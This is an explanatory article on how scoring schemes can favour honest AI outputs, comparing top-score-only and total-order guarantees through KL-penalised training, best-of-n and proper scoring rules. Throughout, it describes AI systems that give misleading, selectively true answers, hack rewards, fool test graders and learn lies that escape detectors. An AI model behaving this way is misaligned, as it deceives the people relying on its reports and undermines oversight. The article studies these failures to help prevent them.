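# Scoring AI outputs for honesty: must only the best-scoring output be honest, or must every honest output outrank every deceptive one?

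## What it means for a score to favour honesty

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, can answer one request in many ways. Developers steer the model by scoring its outputs. A person, another AI model or a formula gives each output a number, higher for better, and the developers train the model towards high-scoring outputs or keep only the best one. In many methods for making AI systems honest, the designers look for a score that favours honesty. Some designs guarantee only that the highest possible score goes to an honest output. A stronger guarantee would place every honest output above every deceptive one. The difference matters because a model often cannot find the highest-scoring output.

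In an honest output, as the term is used here, the system reports what it believes without trying to mislead. The output may still be mistaken. The system writes a deceptive output to make its reader believe something the system does not believe.

Suppose a manager asks an AI system whether the payment program it wrote handles every refund correctly. The system believes it doesn't, because some refunds in foreign currencies come out wrong. It could give a plain honest answer, saying no, some foreign refunds are wrong and the cause is still unknown. It could give a persuasive deceptive answer, saying yes and showing a table of passed tests that leaves out the foreign refunds. Or it could give a fully documented honest answer, saying no and providing the failing refunds, the faulty line of code and a test the manager can run in a minute. The documented answer takes a long investigation, and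 the system produces it about once in 100,000 attempts. It gives the plain answer about four times in five and the deceptive one nearly all the rest of the time.

A scorer that rewards evidence and confidence might give the documented answer 9 points, the deceptive answer 7 and the plain answer 4. The top-scoring answer is honest, so a designer who checks only that answer will be satisfied. But the system usually gives one of the other two answers, and of those, the deceptive one scores higher.

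A score that gives every output a number also ranks every pair of outputs, ties included. A designer who has proved that the top output is honest has therefore also fixed the ranking of the rest, perhaps without looking at it. The remaining question is whether that ranking places every honest output above every deceptive one.

### Where scores come from

A reward model is an AI model that predicts which outputs people will prefer. It learns from comparisons in which people choose between two answers to the same question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a question about the president of South Africa. One answer names Jacob Zuma, while the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking recent sources. The rater prefers the second answer.

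In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, whose verdict is the score. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies a variant in which one model proposes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge decides whether it is correct. The hope is that a model can win by being honest.

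A faithfulness metric measures how well a text matches what it describes, such as how well a summary matches its source document, or how well a model's explanation of its own answer matches the reasoning that actually produced the answer. Anthropic's published guidance for its model Claude sets the second kind of match as a goal.

Scalable oversight is research into how weaker supervisors can check stronger systems, and debate is one of its methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists scalable oversight as a research area but warns that developers could also use it to build capabilities that people cannot reliably monitor. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, there was no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

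The numbers from these sources do not all mean the same thing. A debate judge may only say "correct" or "incorrect". A reward model's scores have a precise meaning in the standard statistical model that Liu and colleagues describe, where the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

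If the refund scores came from such a model, the 3-point gap would mean that raters choose the deceptive answer over the plain one about 95% of the time. Adding 100 points to every answer's score would not change that percentage. A reward model's scores therefore rank answers by their appeal to raters and indicate how decisive each preference is. Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out.

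### How developers use a score

The simplest use is best-of-n, in which the developer draws n outputs from the model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This does not change the model. If the system answers the manager's question ten times, the documented answer will almost certainly not be among the ten, and at least one deceptive answer probably will be.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes outputs, the scorer rates them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. This repeats over many rounds. An output that the model never writes during training receives no reward, however high its score would have been.

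Developers often add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The penalty charges the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of the base model, which is the model as it stood before optimization. Training then maximizes

average score − τ × KL(new model ‖ base model)

KL is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new model's outputs. The constant τ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is larger for making a rare output common than for making a frequent one slightly more frequent, so the documented refund answer starts at a disadvantage under this rule as well.

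The penalty exists because scores are imperfect. A model under strong pressure to raise its score may find outputs that score well without being useful to anyone, such as long, repetitive or stylistically exaggerated answers. This is called reward hacking, where the score rises while what developers wanted to measure gets worse. Best-of-n has the same weakness, and Liu and colleagues note that a larger n can make it worse, because more draws increase the chance of finding an output that scores well only because of the scorer's errors. A procedure's reachable set is the set of outputs it can find within its limits of ability, samples and training. A guarantee about the highest-scoring output helps directly only if that output is in the reachable set.

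### Honesty, truth and what a scorer can see

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an honest system, which asserts only what it believes, from a truthful system, which asserts only what is true. If the refund system wrongly believes that its program works and says so, the answer is honest but false. If it believes that the program fails but says that it works, the answer is deceptive, even if the program turns out to work.

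Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many tests of honesty in AI systems actually measure how much a model knows. Their test pressures a model to state a falsehood, then asks about the same fact several times in neutral terms. It counts a lie when the neutral answers agree with each other but the statement made under pressure contradicts them. Across 27 models available by early 2025, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60).

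That procedure infers a belief from repeated questioning. An ordinary scorer, such as a reward model or a judge, receives only the question and the output, perhaps with some arguments about it, and cannot directly observe what the system believed when it wrote the output. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, illustrate the difficulty with an AI weather reporter. Its developers have readings for temperature, rain and wind, so they can reward correct answers about those, but they have none for sunshine. The system may have a good idea of whether the sun shone, but the developers can only reward answers that look right to them. A system that learns to predict their opinion may therefore earn exactly the same rewards as one that reports its own. From this, the paper proves that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain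 to produce an honest system, even if every piece of feedback during training is correct.

A further problem is that researchers do not agree on when a language model has a belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice. It misleads Alice, but it may only be carrying out a trained response, with no aim of making her believe anything. Calling an output deceptive requires a claim about the system's beliefs and goals, and the output alone may not show whether that claim is true. Some researchers therefore choose a narrower target. *Telling FIBS* (2026) looks for statements that the model believes to be false, and leaves aside intent and misleading truths. This is easier to test but misses part of the problem. Anthropic counts technically true statements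 and selective emphasis as means of deception, and the table in the deceptive refund answer misleads in this way, although every row in it is true.

Evans and colleagues would rather require AI systems to be truthful than honest, partly because outsiders can check a statement against the world. They also see a loophole in honesty tests. If a system benefits from saying something false, training may lead it to believe the falsehood and still pass the test. Scoring for truth closes this loophole, but only where the scorer can find out what is true.

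### Five guarantees, from weakest to strongest

A claim that a score "favours honesty" can mean any of the following.

1. Some honest output is among the best. Deceptive outputs may tie with it. A scorer that gives every answer 10 points meets this condition.
2. Only honest outputs are best. This is the optimum-only guarantee. Every deceptive output scores below the maximum, by an amount that may be tiny, and the order below the top remains open.
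3. Near-best means near-honest. This near-optimum guarantee needs a measure of distance from honesty and a stated bound, for example that any output within 1 point of the maximum contains at most one misleading claim.
4. Moving towards honesty always raises the score. If the system corrects one misleading claim in an answer and leaves the rest alone, the answer gains points.
5. Every honest output beats every deceptive one. This is the total-order guarantee, which leaves the order within each group open. The smallest amount by which an honest output outscores a deceptive one is the margin.

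The refund score meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on the bound. A guarantee about answers within 1 point of the top would hold, but it would not cover the deceptive answer, which scores 2 points below the top. The total-order guarantee fails because the deceptive answer outscores the plain one by 3 points.

The list is only roughly ordered, and a later guarantee does not always imply the earlier ones. Suppose that adding the missing foreign refunds to the deceptive answer, and changing its "yes" to "no", would raise its score from 7 points to 8. The plain honest answer, with 4 points, would still lose to the original deception. Conversely, a score could rank all honest answers above all deceptive ones and still give a large lie more points than a small one. If every honest answer scored 9.00 and every deceptive one 8.99, the total order would hold, but a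 scoring error of two hundredths of a point could put a deceptive answer above an honest one.

A total order is also hard to achieve with a single score, because most scores combine honesty with clarity, usefulness and effort, and honesty would have to outweigh all of these together. Even the least useful honest answer would have to score higher than the most useful answer containing a deception. A total order also doesn't specify where to rank refusals and nonsense, which are neither honest nor deceptive.

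Economists and statisticians have studied similar orderings for datasets. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Data Reliability Scoring*, observe that work on eliciting information has traditionally aimed to make truthful reporting the best option, whereas they want more reliable reports to score higher at every level of reliability. The least demanding of their three orderings puts a perfectly accurate dataset above any other but does not rank the others. The second ranks a dataset above any version that further scrambling could produce from it, within a class of datasets where no single error is more common than the correct entry. The most demanding counts errors, so a hospital file with one false diagnosis must outscore a file of the same patients with four. Because the true diagnoses are hidden, they score such files against indirect evidence, such as blood tests. No score can guarantee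 the error-counting order in every case, even when each possible diagnosis produces a distinct statistical pattern in that evidence and correct entries are at least as common as all errors combined.

Ordinary exam marking can give a lucky bluff the same top mark as a correct answer that the model believes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) analyses tests that give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular AI benchmarks it lists use this marking. A model that has no idea of a stranger's birthday has about one chance in 365 of getting the point by guessing, and no chance if it admits it doesn't know. The guess is misleading if the model presents it as knowledge, but a best guess presented as a guess is honest under the definition that Friedl and colleagues use.

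To change the incentive, the paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses 9 points. A model that is 30% sure of its answer would then score 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points on average by guessing, so it does better to admit that it does not know. A model that is 95% sure would score half a point on average, so it should answer.

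The best choice also depends on what the model can do. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, describe a programming task on which a model has a 10% chance of writing a program that passes the tests and a 50% chance of fooling the scorer. Cheating has the higher expected score, even though a correct program would earn full marks. They propose asking the model for a second output, a confession, and scoring it only for honesty. A lie may fool the judge of the confession half the time too. But admitting to a cheat and showing how it worked is much easier than solving the task, and if the judge accepts such an admission more than half the time, an honest confession becomes the model's best choice.

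## When an honest top score is enough, and when it is not

When an optimizer can't find the highest-scoring output, it returns the highest-scoring one it can find, so the result depends on how the score ranks the outputs it can reach. The calculations below treat every output as either honest or deceptive, ignoring refusals and nonsense.

### The exact condition

Suppose an optimizer picks the highest-scoring output from whatever set it can reach, and ties may go either way. It is guaranteed to pick an honest output from every set that contains one if and only if every honest output outscores every deceptive one.

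To prove the "only if" part, suppose some deceptive output scores at least as high as some honest output. Given a set of just those two, the optimizer may pick the deceptive output although an honest one was available, so a single misranked pair breaks the guarantee. For the "if" part, suppose every honest output outscores every deceptive one. Then in any set that contains an honest output, each deceptive output scores below that honest output and so cannot come first.

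Real optimizers do not face every possible set of outputs. For the reachable sets, it is enough to meet the weaker condition that the best honest output in each set outscores the best deceptive one. A misranked pair does no harm if the two outputs never occur in the same reachable set, or if every reachable set that contains both also contains an honest output that outscores them. In the refund example, the deceptive answer can outscore the plain one without harm as long as the system can also produce the documented answer, which scores higher than both.

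Research on reward hacking makes a similar restriction. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a score unhackable if raising its average can never lower the average of the true objective. Whether a score passes this test depends on which policies (rules for producing outputs) one compares. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two policies, the reference policy and the optimized one.

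### Training with a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty shifts probability among all the outputs instead of picking one. If training succeeds completely, a formula gives the final probabilities. Write p₀(y) for the base model's probability of output y, s(y) for its score, and β for the weight of the penalty, called τ earlier. The training objective given earlier is then to choose the probabilities q that maximize

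Σ q(y) s(y) − β Σ q(y) log[q(y) / p₀(y)]

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof of the solution. Assign each output the weight w(y) = p₀(y) exp(s(y)/β), let Z be the sum of all the weights, and let p*(y) = w(y)/Z. Substituting these into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(q ‖ p*)

The first term does not depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q and p* are identical. The best choice is therefore q = p*, or

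new probability of y = p₀(y) exp(s(y)/β) / Z

Physicists call this a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Researchers who train language models largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

When one compares two outputs a and b, Z cancels out:

p*(a) / p*(b) = [p₀(a) / p₀(b)] × exp([s(a) − s(b)] / β)

So a fixed gap in score multiplies the odds by a factor that grows exponentially as β falls. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to explain reward hacking in image generators. If the score ranks a worse image above a better one, training shifts probability towards the worse image. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that two outputs with equal scores keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the base model, however small β is.

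Now consider a more honest version of the refund system, with a different scorer. It gives the plain honest answer about 95% of the time and the deceptive answer about 5% of the time. It produces the documented honest answer once in a billion attempts. The scores are 5 for the plain answer, 8 for the deceptive one and 10 for the documented one. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Penalty weight β | Plain honest | Deceptive | Documented honest |
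|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 5% | one in a billion |
| 1 | 49% | 51% | under 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 95.5% | under 0.001% |
| 0.2 | under 0.001% | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | under 0.001% | 9% | 91% |

The top-scoring answer is honest in every row. Yet a developer who lowers β from 1 to 0.2 to give the score more influence makes deception almost certain. The documented answer becomes more likely than the deceptive one only when β falls below about 0.113. The model's KL divergence from the base model is about 2.7 at β = 0.5 and about 18.8 in the last row.

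Even the last row is optimistic, because the formula assumes that training finds the best probabilities. In practice, a training run learns only from the answers it draws. A run that draws a million answers from the base model has about one chance in a thousand of drawing the documented answer. If it never draws that answer, lowering β to 0.1 makes the deceptive answer almost certain.

### Best-of-n

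Best-of-n has an exact formula too, which Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses for a small worked example. When all scores differ, best-of-n returns a given output if no draw scores higher and at least one draw is that output. For the deceptive answer, the probability is

(1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ − 0.95ⁿ

This gives 56% at n = 16 and 99.4% at n = 100. The documented answer has an even chance of appearing only after about 693 million draws.

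In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in general that if two scorers differ only in what they place in the top fraction δ of outputs, the average quality of the best-of-n result differs by at most n × δ times the full range of quality. For the documented answer, δ is one billionth, so at n = 100, replacing it with a deceptive answer would change the chance of an honest result by at most one in ten million. A proof that the top-scoring answer is honest therefore gives almost no assurance that the best-of-100 result will be honest.

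Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, reach a related conclusion for every method that samples answers from a base model and scores them. They measure coverage, which compares how often a target policy and the base model give the same answers. For a target that always gives the documented answer, their coefficient is one billion, and a high coefficient means poor coverage. In the worst case, the result falls short of the target by at least

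¼ × √(coverage coefficient × mean squared scoring error)

The error here is an average over the base model's ordinary answers. With a coefficient of one billion, a mean squared error of one billionth permits a shortfall of a quarter of a point. Even a scorer that is almost perfect on ordinary answers may therefore be wrong about the rare ones that an optimum-only guarantee concerns.

Pass-or-fail scores behave differently because many outputs tie. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) concludes that drawing more samples fully compensates for good outputs that the scorer wrongly fails. This is right if no deceptive output passes, because one passing honest output is then enough. But suppose that 5% of outputs are deceptive, and a judge passes half of those and 80% of the honest ones. As more samples are drawn, the share of selected outputs that are deceptive approaches 3.2%, which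 is their share among the outputs that pass. If the judge passes only 20% of honest outputs, that share approaches 11.6%, and drawing more samples does not lower it.

### What a total order buys

Suppose the designers fix the refund scorer so that the deceptive answer gets 4 points instead of 8. Every honest answer now outscores it by at least 1 point.

The KL formula then gives a guarantee for the whole ranking. Each honest output's weight is at least its base probability times exp(lowest honest score/β). Each deceptive output's weight is at most its base probability times exp(highest deceptive score/β). Adding up the weights on each side and dividing gives, for a margin m,

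odds of deception after training ≤ odds before training × exp(−m/β)

So the odds of deception cannot rise, whatever β is and however rare the best honest output is. In the repaired example, the deceptive share falls from 5% to 1.9% at β = 1, to 0.7% at β = 0.5, and to less than 0.04% at β = 0.2. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives some probability to every output the base model can produce, so the deceptive share never reaches zero.

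If every honest output outranks every deceptive one, best-of-n returns a deceptive output only when all n draws are deceptive. This happens with probability qⁿ, where q is the share of the base model's answers that are deceptive. Even if the base model deceives 95% of the time, best-of-n returns a deceptive output only 44% of the time at n = 16 and 0.6% of the time at n = 100.

The size of the margin matters for training but not for best-of-n, which uses only the scores' ranking. With a KL penalty at β = 1, training on the earlier scorer, which gives honest answers 9.00 and deceptive ones 8.99, would reduce the odds of deception by only about 1%, while best-of-n would get the full benefit of the ranking. Small differences in score also slow training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and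 still train a model arbitrarily slowly if it barely separates the outputs that the model usually writes. Their lower bound on training time scales as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so if those outputs' scores differ by a thousandth as much, the bound is 100 times as large.

These guarantees cover only procedures that reweight one base model's outputs, not a developer who compares whole models by their average scores. Suppose model A always gives the plain honest answer and averages 5 points. Model B gives the documented answer 80% of the time and the deceptive answer 20% of the time, and it averages 8.8 with the repaired scorer. The developer would choose model B, the less honest model, even though each honest answer outscores the deceptive one.

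Avoiding this would require a much stricter score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a theorem by Skalse and colleagues. If the policies under comparison include all small variations around some policy, a pair of non-trivial scores is unhackable only if both rank all those policies identically. When the objective is the share of honest outputs, the score must therefore give one value to all honest outputs and one lower value to all deceptive ones, so it cannot reward usefulness. For finite sets of policies, less restrictive unhackable scores exist under a mild condition.

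### Limited ability

A model may be able to produce the best honest output only some of the time. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models to say whether a computer program was correct. The verdict "buggy" earned r points if the model also supplied an input that made the program fail, and nothing if it did not. The verdict "correct" earned b points without any check. On a buggy program, a working demonstration of the bug is honest and earns the most if r is greater than b. But a failed demonstration earns nothing, while bluffing that the program is correct always earns b. A model that succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts averages p × r points by trying, so the researchers predicted that honesty would survive training if p × r exceeded b.

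Across the seven combinations of task and model tested, no run that started with p × r above b collapsed. Some runs that started slightly below b also avoided collapse, because training improved the model's success rate in time.

The clearest comparison comes from logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from given rules, where the same scoring produced mostly honest verdicts from one version of a model and mostly bluffs from another. With r set at 1.39 times b, the original model, which succeeded in 66% of its attempts, began with about 94% honest verdicts. In three training runs, the share of honest verdicts fell to between 4% and 15% within 40 steps and had recovered only to 20–47% after 160. A version given extra training that rewarded only valid proofs succeeded in 77% of its attempts and stayed at least 67% honest throughout under the same scoring. The extra training had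 also stabilized its answers to puzzles where the bluffing verdict is correct, which may explain part of the difference.

Increasing the reward for a working demonstration helps only up to a point. When p × r was three times b, two models trained on code labeled about half of all correct programs as buggy by the end.

Reinforcement learning may also rarely lead a model to produce outputs that it almost never produced before. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on tasks with checkable answers, mostly drawing thousands of answers per question. In six comparisons, at most 2% of the questions the trained model solved were ones the original model had not. After training, one model solved 48 new questions but no longer solved 175 others. Training made existing abilities far more reliable. On a hard graph-colouring task, success on the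 first attempt rose from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every question when given 2,048 attempts. These tasks test reasoning rather than honesty, but the results make it doubtful that ordinary training would discover an honest answer that the model gives only once in a billion attempts.

### Length limits and searches that stop early

A length limit removes outputs directly. The documented refund answer may need several hundred words, while "Yes, all the tests pass" needs five. A 100-word limit leaves only the plain and deceptive answers, and the deceptive one is 3 points ahead under the original scores. Under a total order, the manager would still lose the documentation, but an honest answer would score highest.

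Stopping training early resembles using a strong KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, under idealized learning, the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes linearly over time. A simple update with this property multiplies each output's probability by exp(η × score), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After t updates, the result is the KL formula with β = 1/(ηt), so training longer corresponds to moving down the table of refund answers. With η = 0.01, the deceptive answer passes 50% probability after about 100 updates and reaches 99.96% after 500. The documented answer overtakes it only after about 890.

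Bottman and Oblomkov observed a similar danger in real training. On an easier set of puzzles, with p × r starting at 0.95 times b, four runs fell to 6–48% honest, then recovered to 68–85% by step 160. A developer who had stopped training at the low point would have kept a model that mostly bluffed.

Some searches revise a single answer and keep each change that raises its score. Such a search might start from the plain refund answer, delete the sentence about foreign refunds and change "no" to "yes", which gains 3 points. To reach the documented answer, it would first have to restore the admission and lose those points, so it stops. A total order rules out the original step from honesty to deception, but a search that starts from a deceptive answer can still get stuck there if no available change raises the score. Preventing that requires the fourth guarantee in the earlier list, under which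 every move towards honesty gains points.

Limiting optimization can also protect against a bad scorer. Wahi's worked example has five possible outputs with known true quality. When the scorer overrated two rare, poor outputs, a restricted search ended at a true quality of 0.60, while best-of-n peaked at 0.68 and then sank towards 0.10 as n grew. When the scorer overrated the most common output instead, even the restricted search fell from 0.31 to 0.04. Optimizing less is therefore a good defence when the scorer's errors are on rare outputs. In the refund example, the deceptive answer is fairly common and the best honest one is extremely rare, so moderate optimization reaches the deceptive answer first.

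### When honesty competes with other goals

Sometimes no reachable output is honest and also satisfies every other goal. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company in which AI agents assign tasks on behalf of four employees. Two of the employees privately refuse to work with a colleague, Bob, after repeated harassment, but one of them has to work with him. Another agent keeps asking for reasons. An agent representing one of the two can give a false reason, reveal the secret, refuse to explain or give in. Each honest option sacrifices the employee's privacy, a finished schedule or the employee's wish.

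Nobody told the agents to deceive, but of the 135 agents running on openly available models that pursued the wish to avoid Bob, 107 gave false or misleading reasons. The researchers define deception by behaviour, without requiring intent, so some of these cases may not meet the stricter definition used here. An honest answer that kept the secret, completed the schedule and satisfied the employee would presumably score highest on any sensible scale, but no such answer existed once someone insisted on a reason.

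How much a model values honesty also seems to matter. Ren and colleagues asked various models to choose between outcomes, and used the choices to estimate how much each model valued honest outcomes over dishonest ones. Models that valued honesty more tended to lie less, although the correlation was only moderate. A model that treats honesty as one value among several may lie whenever its other values together outweigh honesty.

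### The price of a total order

Suppose a developer scores each output for usefulness and subtracts a penalty P whenever a detector flags it as deceptive. The detector flags a particular deceptive output with probability d, the detection rate, and an honest output with probability f, the false-alarm rate. On average, the honest output scores higher if

(d − f) × P > usefulness of the deceptive output − usefulness of the honest output

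A total order requires this for every pair, so the left-hand side must exceed the whole range of usefulness. The condition covers every deception, so d must be the detection rate for the one that is hardest to detect, which can be much lower than the average. If false-alarm rates also vary between honest outputs, f must be the highest of those rates.

Suppose usefulness runs from 0 to 10 and the detector wrongly flags 5% of honest outputs. If it catches every kind of deception 90% of the time, any penalty above 11.8 points is enough. If it catches one kind only 10% of the time, the penalty must exceed 200 points, and honest outputs then lose more than 10 points on average to false alarms. If it flags some kind of deception no more often than it flags honest outputs, no penalty is large enough.

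Even a sufficient penalty ranks honest outputs above deceptive ones only in their average scores. If best-of-n checks each output once, it compares the scores from that one check, so a deceptive output that the detector misses will beat an equally useful honest one that triggers a false alarm.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, give 2 points for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. A lie that the detector catches with probability d averages 2 − 3d points, so the truth scores higher once d exceeds one third. Their detectors caught between about 35% and 99.8% of lies, depending on how many false alarms the researchers allowed. At those rates, the average lie scores about the same as the truth or lower. But a model that learns which lies escape detection can score 2 points with each of them, and some of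 the models they trained deceived in more than 85% of their answers.

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have derived penalties for a similar purpose. *ROSARL* (2023) studies the smallest penalty that makes the best policy minimize its chance of reaching an unsafe state, and finds that this penalty depends on the size of the environment and how far the agent can control what happens. That guarantee covers only the best policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) analyzes how large the penalty must be for every safe action to have a higher long-term value than every unsafe one, which is closer to requiring every honest output to outrank every deceptive one. Its proof assumes that an unsafe action leads to a recognizable unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, but a successful deception may never lead to anything the scorer can recognize.

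### Useful answers with trivial deceptions

Ranking every honest output above every deceptive one can be undesirable even when deception is detected perfectly. It places the honest answer "I can't tell whether the program works" above a thorough and accurate report on the refunds that ends with an insincere "I really enjoyed this task". Most managers would prefer the report. A scorer that adds up honesty and usefulness could rank the report higher, but only if enough usefulness can outweigh some deception.

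One reply is to treat honesty as a threshold instead of a term in a sum. The developer discards every output that fails an honesty test, then picks the most useful of the rest. Wahi lists such filters among the defences against reward hacking, and notes that hard constraints can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than a penalty for drifting from the base model. Decision theorists call a preference non-Archimedean when no amount of one good makes up for a loss of another. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that AI safety needs preferences of this kind.

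A strict threshold still ranks the unhelpful honest answer above the report. But the unhelpful answer is chosen only if nothing more useful passes the threshold, and a system that can write the report can usually write it without the insincere last line. The objection still applies where the deception is hard to remove, as in the dispute over working with Bob. A developer could then let trivial deceptions pass, but would need a way to rate how serious each deception is. Selecting for usefulness will also favour outputs that deceive as much as the threshold allows whenever deception makes them more useful.

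A threshold also depends on the detector. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are deceptive, and a filter removes 90% of those along with 5% of the honest ones. Only about 0.6% of the answers that pass are deceptive. But if the deceptive answers look more useful than the honest ones, picking the answer that looks most useful from 100 that pass yields a deceptive one about 42% of the time.

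## Scoring rules for forecasts: an honest optimum and an uncertain ranking below it

Forecasts allow a closer look at these guarantees, because a forecast is only a number or a short list of numbers, and one can calculate how a score ranks all of them. Suppose the manager asks the refund system how likely the payment program is to fail this week. The system believes that the chance is 70%, but it could report any other figure. At the end of the week, the manager learns what happened and scores the forecast. (Peer prediction, a different family of methods, is for questions whose answers nobody ever learns.)

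A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. Statisticians often write these rules as losses, so lower scores are better here until the discussion turns to training rewards. One obvious rule, which uses the gap between the forecast and the outcome as the loss, rewards exaggeration. It counts a failure as 1 and no failure as 0. If the system believes the program has a 70% chance of failing and says so, its loss is 0.3 when the program fails and 0.7 when it doesn't, so it expects an average loss of 0.42. If it instead claims to be certain of failure, it expects an average loss of only 0.30.

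### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a lower expected loss than the forecaster's real belief. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. *Optimal probabilistic forecasts* (Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues, 2020) gives the formal definitions. These two properties correspond to the first two guarantees in the earlier list.

The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier rule, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. It squares the gap between the forecast q and the outcome. If the forecaster believes that the event has probability p, the expected loss is

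p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on the report. The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the honest report is the only optimum. For the refund system, the average penalty is now 0.21 for an honest report and 0.30 for claiming certainty.

The same equation gives a near-optimum guarantee. If a report's expected loss is within ε of the minimum, the report is within √ε of the forecaster's belief. For example, a report within 0.01 of the minimum misstates the belief by at most 10 percentage points. The fourth guarantee also holds, because moving the report towards the belief always lowers the expected loss. With more than two possible outcomes, the rule adds up the squared gaps, and the excess loss is the squared straight-line distance between the reported and believed probabilities.

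Under the logarithmic rule, a forecast's loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. A 70% forecast of failure loses 0.36 if the program fails and 1.20 if it doesn't. The loss is infinite if the forecast gave zero probability to what happened. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, notes that the extra expected loss from misreporting under this rule is the KL divergence, which is zero only for the honest report, so the logarithmic rule is strictly proper as well.

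### Order among the wrong forecasts

Strict properness compares the honest report with every other report, but does not directly compare two wrong reports. Fissler and Ziegel (2018), in *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, make this point about strict consistency, the same property for reports of a single feature of a distribution, such as its average. They write that strict consistency justifies comparing two forecasts only if one of them is correct.

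Wrong forecasts can be compared using a further property called order-sensitivity. If one forecast lies between the truth and another forecast, its expected loss must be no higher than the other's. For single-number forecasts, strict consistency implies order-sensitivity under mild conditions, roughly that the quantity being forecast changes smoothly when two probability distributions are blended.

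If the true chance of failure is 90%, a forecast of 80% has a lower expected loss than a forecast of 50% under any strictly proper rule. Such a rule gives the 80% forecast the lower expected loss when the true chance is 80%, and the 50% forecast the lower expected loss when it is 50%. Because 80% is three quarters of the way from 50% to 90%, a forecast's expected loss at a true chance of 80% is three quarters of its expected loss at 90% plus one quarter of its expected loss at 50%. The 80% forecast has the higher expected loss at 50%, so it can have the lower one at 80% only if it also has the lower one at 90%.

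This argument fails for a report of the most likely category, which jumps from one value to another. Suppose the program has no bugs with probability 50%, one bug with probability 10% and two bugs with probability 40%. A natural rule gives a penalty of 1 for naming the wrong number and 0 for naming the right one. The correct report is "none". "One" is closer to it than "two" but has a higher expected penalty, 0.9 compared with 0.6. No other strictly consistent rule avoids this problem, because a result by Lambert, cited by Fissler and Ziegel, shows that when reports are limited to separate values, either all strictly consistent rules are order-sensitive or none is.

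When a report contains several numbers, "between" can be understood in different ways, and Fissler and Ziegel study three. The most demanding version requires any forecast closer to the truth, by some measure of distance, to have a lower expected loss. A weaker one requires the expected loss to fall whenever one number moves closer to its true value and none of the others moves further away. The weakest requires this only when the forecast moves along a straight line to the truth. The blending argument shows that every strictly proper rule for a full list of probabilities meets the weakest requirement. The Brier rule also meets the most demanding one, for straight-line distance.

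Fissler and Ziegel also prove two results that matter for optimizers. Under mild conditions, the expected loss has no local minimum except at the truth, so a search that improves a forecast in small steps does not get stuck at a wrong one. With one more continuity condition, a forecast whose expected loss is close enough to the minimum must be close to the truth. The required closeness may depend on the true distribution, so this guarantee is weaker than the Brier rule's, which has one bound that holds in every case.

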